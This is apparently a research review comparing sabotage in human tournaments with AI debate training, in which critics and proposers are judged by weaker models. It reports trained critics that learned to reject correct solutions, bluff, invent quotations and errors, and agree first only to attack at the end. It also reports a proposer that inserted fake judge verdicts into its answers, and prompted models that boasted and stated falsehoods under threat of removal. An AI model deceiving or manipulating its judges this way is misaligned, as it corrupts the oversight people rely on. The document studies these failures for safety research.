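Outside the laboratory, the most common form of sabotage may be withholding help. Drago and Garvey surveyed workers in Australian manufacturing and found that they helped each other less where promotion brought larger gains. A worker who doesn't pass on useful information breaks no rule and can always claim to have been too busy. But the evidence is indirect. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, the survey asked workers how inclined others in their group were to help, and a company's culture could have influenced both the answers and its promotion system.

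### Evidence from sport

Saboteurs at work hide what they do, so most field evidence comes from sport, where referees record offences. Amegashie describes a study of 1,422 fights at judo world championships. Judo rules penalise fighters who break up an opponent's attack in an unsportsmanlike way, but a 2009 rule change removed the penalty for the first such offence. Recorded offences then increased considerably. Since the prize for winning was the same, this is fairly good evidence that people respond to the penalty for sabotage as well as to the reward, although referees may also have been readier to call a first offence once it carried no penalty.

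From the 1995–96 season, a win in the Spanish football league earned three points instead of two, while a draw still earned one. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams responded by fielding more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and that they committed more fouls. Carpenter and colleagues add that the number of goals did not change overall, so the extra attacking and the extra obstruction seem to have cancelled out. The same teams also played in another competition whose rewards stayed the same, which gave the study a useful comparison.

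A second study of the same change, by del Corral and colleagues, found that teams in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off. This fits the incentive, because a winning team that conceded an equaliser now lost two points instead of one. Teams were less likely to have a player sent off when the difference in goals was large and a foul could hardly affect the result.

The number of defenders a team fields is a poor measure of sabotage, because stopping the other side from scoring is a normal part of the game. Fouls are a better measure, but players also commit them by accident or by arriving late to a tackle. The football studies can show that teams changed how they played, but they can't separate deliberate harm from harder play as cleanly as an experiment can.

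### Who attacks whom

In judo, lower-ranked fighters committed more of these offences, and fighters committed them more often against higher-ranked opponents. Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues found a similar pattern in German football. In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, they used betting odds to identify the favourite in 765 matches and found that favourites made more successful tackles while underdogs committed more fouls. They argue that productive effort is harder for a weaker team, so it turns to destructive effort instead. Some of the difference may simply be because weaker teams have the ball less and so have more occasion to foul.

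Ability only partly explains who gets sabotaged, because people mainly target whoever is most likely to keep them from winning. In an earlier experiment by Harbring, Irlenbusch and others, strong contestants sabotaged each other more than they sabotaged weak ones. In another, by Gürtler and colleagues, three people competed over several stages, and whoever was ahead before the last stage was sabotaged most. Participants learned to work less hard in the early stages to avoid taking the lead.

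Close contests seem to attract more sabotage than one-sided ones. In some horse races, the better horses carry extra weight to give the others a chance. Amegashie reports that in 9,646 British races in 2010, participants were substantially more likely to commit interference, such as knocking into another horse, in these handicap races. In theory, this is because a small push matters most when the result could go either way.

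These findings agree with Chen and Münster's prediction that the most able contestants usually face the most sabotage. They also mean that sabotage in peer review adds systematic bias as well as random noise. The students who undercounted envelopes took credit mainly from those who had made the most, which narrowed the gap in credit between good and mediocre workers.

### What carries over to trained models

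These studies are better evidence about what makes sabotage more or less common than about how much to expect from AI. People sabotage more when the prize is larger and when they have less to lose by it, and they target rivals whose drop in rank would help them. These patterns don't depend on being human, but how much people sabotage does, because conscience and reputation restrain them.

In Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, a winner's payoff combines the prize with the discomfort of looking like a cheat. The reward in a debate includes only the prize. A language model may begin training with something that works like that discomfort, because it has learned from human writing and its developer has probably already trained it to be honest. But reward can override this reluctance to cheat, as it overrode the instruction to be fair that Kenton and colleagues gave their "Honest Broker" critics.

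Fear of retaliation also restrains people. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that contestants in laboratory experiments retaliated when they could, and that this threat deterred sabotage. In one of those experiments, revealing who had committed the sabotage was enough to reduce it. A critic that sees each answer once, before a judge with no memory of earlier cases, faces no such threat. Agents that review each other repeatedly might face one, but only if they can tell who wrote which review and if training credits each review with its later consequences.

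The ranking game is probably the closest human equivalent to reinforcement learning. Players tried a method, saw whether it worked and tried again, and by the fourth round nearly all of them were using one that did. They needed permission to cheat, because most people would hesitate to do it in real coursework. A model can learn to write unfair reviews just by producing one occasionally and getting more reward for it, and it has far more than four rounds in which to learn.

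The largest difference between human and AI reviewers is probably scale. Human reviewers differ, so a few cheats among many honest people do limited harm to an average. Suppose eight people assess work that deserves credit for 12 envelopes. If one of them reports zero and the rest are honest, the average falls to 10.5. If seven report zero, it falls to 1.5. In the paper-uses experiment, about one person in 17 scored as selfishly as possible, so seven cheats out of eight would be very unlikely with human reviewers. But a developer who asks the same trained model for seven reviews is consulting one reviewer seven times. If training has taught the model to mark rivals down, all seven reviews will probably do so, and collecting more won't help.

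The students were more willing to understate quality ratings than counts, and AI models may develop a similar preference for a different reason. A person can give a harsh quality rating and still feel honest, which is harder after counting 14 envelopes and writing down ten. A model doesn't need to feel honest, but if its developer can check only one kind of claim, training will discourage false claims only of that kind. The model may then learn to complain about clarity or rigour instead of naming an error that somebody could look up.

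Students in the envelope experiment worked less because they expected unfair marks. The same can happen to a proposer in training without any such expectation. Suppose a careful answer would score 0.9 from fair reviewers and a careless one 0.5. If rivals take 0.3 off the careful answer because it threatens them and leave the careless one alone, the difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Training then rewards care much less, and random variation in the scores can more easily hide the remaining difference.

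Some people sabotaged others without any financial motive, such as those who gave low marks in the tournament where marks didn't count. Models may do the same even if they have no feelings to hurt, because they learn from text written by people. The reviewers that Li and colleagues simulated with language models were harsher towards outsiders than their reward could explain. A developer who finds hostile reviews therefore can't attribute them to the reward without also checking how the model behaved before training.

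The students who filled envelopes and the artists who drew pictures could also win by doing better work, and most put more effort into that than into harming others. A critic in a debate doesn't have that option, so the human evidence is much weaker for critics than for agents that both answer and review.

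## What critics trained to win have learned

In 2026, two research teams trained critics that had no answer of their own and earned reward only when a judge rejected the proposer's answer. Both teams used competition mathematics so that they could check the proposers' answers without telling the judge which were correct. In both experiments, the proposers got better at mathematics and the critics learned to attack correct solutions. The teams reached different conclusions about how well the judges handled these attacks and why the critics made them.

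### The Qwen experiment

The smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, as both proposer and critic. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard collection of school competition questions. In the short version, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it and the judge decided. In the long version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke once more, so the critic had the last word in both. Each piece of text, including private reasoning, could be at most 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words.

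The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or another copy of the Qwen model that stayed fixed during training. For comparison, the researchers trained proposers with no critic, rewarding some for the judge's approval and others for matching the true answer. They expected these runs to give the lower and upper bounds on performance.

With the Llama judge, proposers trained by debate did end up with accuracy between the two. With the Qwen judge, all four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add.

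But the judges' verdicts got worse. In the long debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

Transcripts showed that the critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. In the long debates, they also learned to call the solution correct in their first critique and incorrect in their final turn, so the proposer had no objection to rebut while it could still reply.

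The proposers' accuracy still kept rising. The researchers ran each method only once, so luck could explain some of the gaps between methods. They also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge-only runs. The evidence about behavior is stronger because the critics showed the same habits with both judges.

### The Gemini experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them by itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon exceeded it.

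The proposer's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r, the vote shares described earlier, with eight votes per answer. Both players could reason privately at length before writing the text the judge saw. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so a real gap in the reasoning didn't count against a solution that reached the right number.

The researchers trained on half of the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

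| Reward for the proposer | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Match with the true answer | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

Three of the four debate runs differed in the critic's word limit, and the fourth used a different prompt. The critic closed 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the judge-only runs and the run with true answers, or about 45%. That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with true answers. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

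They consider the behaviour after the peak more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write the judge's verdict into its solutions. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

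In one of these problems, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come next, which leaves only 2⁷ = 128 orders. It also added imaginary reviews in which the critic found no flaws, and the judge accepted its answer.

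Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily in the runs without a critic and stayed stable for much longer in the debates.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. So at any given step, the proposer in a debate had probably changed less than one trained alone, and had less opportunity to learn tricks. Slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy in the debates levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. Training a proposer alone at the same slow rate would show how much the critic contributed.

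### Nitpicks, bluffs and real errors

The Gemini critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It settled on two kinds of objection. One pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. The other quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles seldom won a majority but sometimes won a few votes, which is enough under the 1 − r rule for training to reinforce them.

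Even the critics given the "Honest Broker" prompt ended up nitpicking, although their instructions said that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of their role.

The critic could be very useful when the proposer had made a real mistake. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression, and assumed that a certain quantity could go as low as about 3.62. The critic pointed out that the equation at that value had only one real root, but the problem required three positive ones. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer.

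In another problem, the proposer correctly found the two values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself about sequences that begin with zero, and called this the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its prompt. The judge checked the case and dismissed the objection. The critic overlooked the more reasonable objection that one of the two values gives the sequence −2, 0, 0, which some textbooks wouldn't call geometric because the ratio is zero.

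Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the two players were still improving by pitting each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer at about 40%. The results showed no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and lying starts to win again. But the versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

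### Word limits

These results depend on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. In the main runs, the prompt stated a word limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to how far it exceeded that limit.

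With a 150-word limit, the longest tested, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers describe the critic's capital letters and talk of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" as apparent judge hacking, or winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. They expect judge hacking to be the normal outcome of debate training with current models unless the developer restricts the players.

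The experiment doesn't show that a critic rewarded only for winning is safe by default. A critic limited to 100 words has room for perhaps one argument, and it is unlikely to win with one the judge can easily dismiss. With unlimited space, it can raise ten doubts and might win if the judge accepts just one.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To test a judge that depends more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes, which even this judge could confirm. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts got worse faster than the normal judge's.

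The judge's verdicts were most reliable when the proposer could reply to the critique, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with the proposer alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply.

In one of these exchanges, the critic urged the judge to look carefully at a derivative without naming an error. The proposer explained why the derivative was correct, and the judge accepted the proposer's correct answer. But the proposer also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic in its replies.

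In preliminary runs with the normal judge, replies showed no benefit. That judge already handled the critic's objections adequately, so there was less for a reply to correct.

### Draws, frozen critics and pairs of answers

Kenton and colleagues tried several other arrangements, some only in preliminary runs. Neither debates that could end in a draw nor debates with a frozen critic, one that didn't learn, did better than training without a critic. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The frozen-critic result supports this, but they give few details of those runs, and a better frozen critic might have changed the outcome. In *RLAC*, the frozen critic did no worse than the trained one on factual accuracy, though partly because the proposer wrote less.

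Judge hacking happened faster when Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions, apparently because the comparison trained the proposer more efficiently towards whatever the judge liked. They had hoped that a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one easier to see. The reward was rank-based but there was no critic, so competition alone evidently doesn't protect a judge, and a critic's objections have to contain information the judge can use.

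Finally, Kenton and colleagues trained critics on true labels, using solutions from a proposer that didn't learn. When a critic earned reward for correctly labeling solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When it earned reward only if the judge reached the correct verdict, it improved slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

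The model could therefore recognise many correct solutions, but the critic in the main experiment kept objecting to them because its reward gave it no reason to use that ability. The slow progress with the judge suggests that rewarding critics for correct verdicts may not be enough to fix this, because a critic can know the truth and still fail to convince the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise reports that a critic's better knowledge is useful only if the judge treats the critic's opinion as a claim to check.

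### Why the two teams disagree

The paper on the Qwen experiment attributes the critic's behaviour to the rules of the debate. The critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, had no reason to be honest, and spoke last. The researchers expect similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks.

Kenton and colleagues blame the other team's set-up. They argue that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and that the judge and critic had little to learn about assessing the solutions. In their view, this led the other team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and let their model reason for longer.

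| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability at the start | About a third or more unsolved at the start |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | Much longer |
| Critic's visible text | Up to 768 tokens per turn, in one or two turns | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the version with a reply |
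| Main measure of the judge | Share of correct verdicts | Correlation with the truth |

Easy problems probably made things worse, because they left the critic few real errors to find, as in the earlier example where 95 of 100 answers were correct. A critic with little room to reason is also less able to find the errors that remain, but it can still use harsh language, which requires no reasoning.

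But the Gemini experiment supports the other team's explanation too. The Gemini critic had hard problems and plenty of room to reason, yet it stopped conceding and learned to nitpick. Critics seem to object to everything because of the reward, while the success of those objections depends largely on the strength of the judge and the limits on the critic.

Critique length may explain the different results at least as well as problem difficulty does. The Qwen critics could write several times as much as the Gemini critics, and in the long version they could write twice per debate. When Kenton and colleagues removed their own word limit, their judge was swayed as well, on the same hard problems with the same long reasoning. Rerunning the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit would be a cheap test, since the original runs cost about $250 each.

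The evidence is mixed on whether speaking last gives the critic an advantage. The tactic of agreeing first and attacking later depends on speaking last, and letting the proposer reply protected the weakened Gemini judge. However, a reply also gives the judge more information, so the improvement may not come from the order of turns. The normal Gemini judge performed adequately even when the critic spoke last.

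The judge's instructions may also have mattered. The Gemini judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and its prompt included a warning that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. The Qwen team's judge assessed the validity of the proposal and chose among three verdicts, which the researchers were unsure they had defined well. A critic that complains about an incomplete proof has a better chance of persuading the judge when the instructions leave it unclear whether a proof is required.

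The teams also measured different things. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 70 of them correct, the judge reached 78 correct verdicts alone and 73 with a critic that always objected. But the Matthews correlation rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, because the critic raised the rejection rate by 30 percentage points for wrong answers and by only 20 for right ones. The number of correct verdicts still fell because there were more right answers than wrong ones. The difference in measures can't account for the whole disagreement, but a stable correlation doesn't rule out a large increase in false rejections.

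### What false objections cost the proposer

The Qwen proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its correct answers. This can happen because the researchers subtracted the average reward for a problem from each attempt's reward, as GRPO does, so a critic that lowers every score by the same amount does not affect the proposer's training.

In a hypothetical set of eight attempts at one problem, four are right and four are wrong. Early in training, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Subtracting the average acceptance rate gives right answers a score of +0.25 and wrong ones −0.25. Later, the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the scores shrink to +0.075 and −0.075. Training still pushes the proposer towards right answers, but less than a third as strongly.

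The signal also becomes less reliable. If the judge gives each attempt a single yes or no, the chance that all eight get the same verdict rises from about 2% to 33%, and when they do, the proposer learns nothing from the problem. Averaging several votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, makes this less likely. If the judge eventually rejected everything, the proposer would stop learning, and if it rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, the proposer would get worse. Something like this may have happened when accuracy collapsed in the Gemini runs without a word limit.

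Kenton and colleagues came close to testing the harm directly. In debates judged by the weakened judge, they told some critics to get the wrong verdict by any means, including lies, and told the proposers to give wrong answers. During training, the proposers stopped following their instructions and solved the problems properly, because wrong answers tended to lose. The critics kept inventing arithmetic errors because the judge continued to believe them. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but the proposers reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

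This is fairly good evidence that a proposer can learn from a dishonest critic. It doesn't show that dishonesty is harmless, because the ordinary critics in the comparison were also bluffing before that judge. An honest critic might have produced a better proposer than either kind of critic did.

Accuracy also measures only part of what the proposer learns. Even in the debates, the Gemini proposer took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. A solution could also reach the right number through bad reasoning. Neither experiment measured whether constant false objections made the proposers defensive, long-winded or reluctant to use unusual methods. Such effects would matter more for essays or research plans than for problems with a single numerical answer.

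### Isolating the effect of the reward

Comparing critics that differ only in how they are rewarded is a fairer test of rank-based reward than comparing debate training to training a proposer alone. The second comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because adding a critic, even an honest one, also gives the judge more information.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, made a comparison of this kind in 2026 without training any models. The researchers had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 tasks in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge read each critique and estimated the chance that the solution was right. The researchers could then imitate training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best under the judge's estimates. For example, they could score a solution by the judge's estimate after an ordinary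 critique, or after the most damaging of ten.

Judges generally picked more accurate solutions when given an ordinary critique. In programming and formal proof, picking the judge's favorite solutions without a critique had lowered accuracy, and the critique counteracted this. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's estimate over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging one helped little except in programming debates with a reply.

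This suggests that much of a critic's benefit may come from having one at all rather than from rewarding it for winning. But the ordinary critics weren't neutral, because their prompt forbade them to concede that a solution was right. The experiment therefore tested the effect of selecting critics that win, not the effect of an adversarial stance. Arcadia Alignment also cautions that the result is inconclusive. Selecting from 50 critiques can only find tactics the model already uses, whereas training can gradually develop a new one and extend it to every problem. The two-faced critics in the Qwen experiment may have learned their tactic through this kind of gradual training.

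In one of the group's examples, selection rewarded a critique that reached the right verdict through a false calculation. A program used a wrong formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. In the simplest case that exposes the error, two outer points are joined to a central starting point. The formula gives 6, but the true average is 5, because the first outer point takes one move to reach and the other takes four more on average. A weak critique also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work there. The winning critique calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong. The judge didn't notice the miscalculation and lowered its estimated probability that the program was right to zero.

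A direct test would train two critics from the same starting model, with the same prompt, word limit, judge and learning rate, each alongside its own proposer. Both proposers would earn r, the share of votes in their favour. The critics' rewards would be:

| | Critic rewarded for winning | Critic rewarded for correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's answer is wrong | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Proposer's answer is right | 1 − r | r |

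The two critics have the same incentive to expose a wrong answer. Their incentives differ only when the answer is right, because the critic rewarded for winning gains from a false objection and the other loses. If the critic rewarded for winning made more false objections, the reward would be the cause. If its proposer still became as accurate as the other critic's proposer, the false objections would have done little harm, at least on that task.

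Kenton and colleagues have already used the reward in the right-hand column, but their proposer didn't learn, so their results can't show how the reward would affect one that does. They also warn against comparing those rewards with the rewards in their main experiment.

This test would need separate models for the proposer and critic. The right-hand column uses the true answers, so a single model playing both roles could learn mathematics from the critic's rewards and then solve the problems better as the proposer. The test would also need several runs of each kind, because adding a critic in the Gemini experiment helped by only about two percentage points, and the difference between two kinds of critic could easily be smaller.

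## When competition produces false objections and when it does not

Critics trained to win learned to attack correct solutions, but those experiments combined a rival, a particular kind of task and a judge that the critic could sometimes fool. Other studies vary one or two of these conditions at a time, and they suggest that the idea of a contest matters less than whether anyone checks the contestants' claims.

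### A threat in the prompt

*The Hunger Game Debate* tests what happens when models are only told that they are competing. Several models worked on the same task over multiple rounds. In each round, they read everything from the earlier rounds and then wrote their proposals at the same time. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser "will receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform". It also said that completing the task came first.

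The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, four leading models from 2025. They answered hard factual questions, drafted proposals on open research questions and wrote short persuasive essays on social topics. Another model rated their answers for boasting, inflammatory language, aggression and flattery, which together make up an "over-competition" score. For the proposals and essays, the researchers extracted claims and compared them with search results to get a factuality score between 0 and 1. Topic drift is the share of cases in which the answers moved significantly away from the topic over the rounds, although the paper's formula would also count a significant move towards it.

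| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat | With the threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Factual questions: topic drift | 14.7% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions: topic drift | 25.4% | 17.5% | 5.4% |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
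| Essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Essays: topic drift | 14.7% | 80.7% | 9.1% |
| Essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language and then aggression. The over-competition score on the open tasks reached about six times its level on factual questions. The researchers think this is because an open task has no right answer for the models to converge on. Drift rose sharply in the essays but fell on the research questions, so the threat didn't always distract the models from the topic.

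The fair judge commented on each proposal after every round, using criteria such as correctness, clarity and novelty. Its comments made the models less combative and kept them on topic. Answers to the open-ended questions became more factual, but accuracy on the factual questions halved. The researchers suggest that the judge made the models agree sooner and discouraged the guesses that a difficult search needs. So the politeness of a debate is a poor indicator of whether it is reaching the right answer.

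A biased judge, which favoured certain models whatever they wrote, also reduced aggression, but it led the models to flatter the judge. A third arrangement, in which the models voted on which proposal was worst, also calmed the debates, although deliberately negative votes against rivals became more common as the rounds went on and models were eliminated.

None of these measures counts false objections. An aggressive reply may point out a real error, and a low factuality score may come from a model exaggerating its own case. The study is better evidence that a threat makes models boast and say false things than that it makes them invent faults in each other's work.

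A threat in a prompt also differs from a trained reward, because training reinforces whatever wins, whether or not the prompt mentions a contest. Here, a losing model at worst dropped out of the debate, and the models' weights never changed. The models wrote as people might write in the situation the prompt described, though to different degrees. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted most, while GPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o, which took part in a larger group of ten, were fairly restrained.

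### Critics that are free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes most of the rivalry. The proposer answers a question, and the critic then decides whether to agree. Both make two speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The prompt for the code tasks describes the exercise as a collaborative review. Both players can win if the answer is right and the critic agrees, but the critic loses if it disputes an answer the judge accepts.

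The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems and two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. For comparison, each judge also assessed answers that the proposer defended without a critic.

The main measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are right. The table gives errors as percentages of all answers, first without a critic and then with one.

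| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
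| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, where the judge accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. It made no significant difference in the other two. In the Qwen training experiment, by contrast, the judges increasingly rejected correct solutions.

But the researchers didn't train the critics to win. The critics were ordinary models prompted to cooperate, and the "Honest Broker" critics showed that such a prompt offers little protection once the reward conflicts with it. The study shows that a critic can help a judge without inventing many faults, but not whether the critic would stay honest if training rewarded it for every rejection.

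### False objections without a motive

Even these critics sometimes objected to correct answers. The paper reports such objections in 0.8% to 1.7% of all logic cases and 3.0% to 10.7% of all code cases. The rates are higher when calculated as a share of correct answers only. The weakest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, disputed about 16% of the correct programs it reviewed, and about a third of all its objections were false. About 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's objections were false.

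The transcripts suggest that these were mistakes. In one programming task, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a line that reduced a counter at the end of each step, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. In one grid puzzle, a critic worked out the right rule and the right row of numbers, then misread a 6 in the proposer's answer as a 7 and called it an illegal colour.

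When the proposers pointed out these mistakes, both critics repeated them. The rules may partly explain this, because debaters couldn't change sides during a debate. A critic that had committed to a false objection had to either defend it or abandon its position without saying so.

The task affects how easily such mistakes pass for real objections. Anyone can test a claim about a grid puzzle against several worked examples, but a false trace of a program looks much like a true one unless the judge runs the program or repeats every step. This probably explains why critics made more false objections about code, although the study used different models for the two tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

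If a critic like Qwen3.5-35B disputed 16% of correct programs both before and after training, the rate after training would not be evidence against the reward.

### A critic worth hearing and a judge that checks

The paper gives two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic did this no better than the judge did after reading only the answer. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because all five debaters were.

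A further test supports this condition. The researchers kept the debates between the Qwen3.5-122B models but replaced the judge with another copy of that model. The macro-F1 score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 without a critic, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with one. The benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge already had much of the information the critic could provide.

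The second condition is that the judge must test objections instead of repeating them. Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done its own checking. In debates, the judges in the three successful pairs had done so at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer, but 31% when it also heard a critic. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. Hearing a critic seems to have made these two judges less careful. No person verified the labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for a small labelling error to explain.

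In one programming problem, a critic's objection helped the judge find a real error. The program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, where a node's subtree size counts the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem, added one trivial case and accepted the program. The critic then argued that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1. The judge rederived this and tried three nodes, where the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The program's check allowed totals of 3 and 4, so the judge rejected the program.

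In another problem, the gpt-oss judge evaluated a program that printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic correctly identified this input as a failure but wrongly predicted that the program would print 0. The judge produced a table in which the program had a special rule for this input and printed 1, and it dismissed the objection with 99% confidence. The program had no such rule, but the table would have looked like careful checking to anyone who didn't read the code.

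Judges can also invent faults themselves. In one debate, both players correctly agreed that a program worked, but the Qwen judge claimed that one line would overwrite the end of a list, which the line above it prevented. The judge's prompt had strongly urged it to be sceptical and to work through an example of its own. Telling a judge to be sceptical doesn't reliably make it check well. When the researchers removed both instructions, the Qwen judge did better when working without a critic, and the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because more of its verdicts came out in a format that the software couldn't read.

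The evidence for the two conditions comes from only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so we can't tell how much each one matters. The judges in the successful pairs may also simply have copied the critics, since their scores ended up within three points of the critics' own. Copying works fairly well when the critic is honest and well informed, but a judge who copies a critic that always objects will reject every correct answer. The second condition may therefore matter much more for a critic trained to win than it did in this study.

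### Replies help right and wrong answers alike

A judge might resist false objections better if the proposer can answer them. The weakened Gemini judge's verdicts were most reliable when the proposer could reply. But in the three successful pairs here, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. These critics made few false objections, so the proposer had little to correct.

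The smallest Qwen judge received the most false objections. The later speeches reduced the cases where it rejected a right answer from 11.4% to 7.5% of the total, but raised the cases where it accepted a wrong one from 11.1% to 14.9%. The proposer's defence persuaded this judge about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong.

Arcadia Alignment found a similar problem with formal proofs. Adding a reply increased the proposer's chance of winning but lowered the accuracy of the proofs the judge preferred. In the programming tasks and grid puzzles, a reply improved accuracy. The value of a reply seems to depend on whether the judge can tell a good defence from one that is merely confident.

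### Answering before listening

A judge can also guard against false objections by working out its own answer first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied judges that accept wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is the reverse of believing a false objection, but in both cases the judge relies on someone else's claim instead of its own work.

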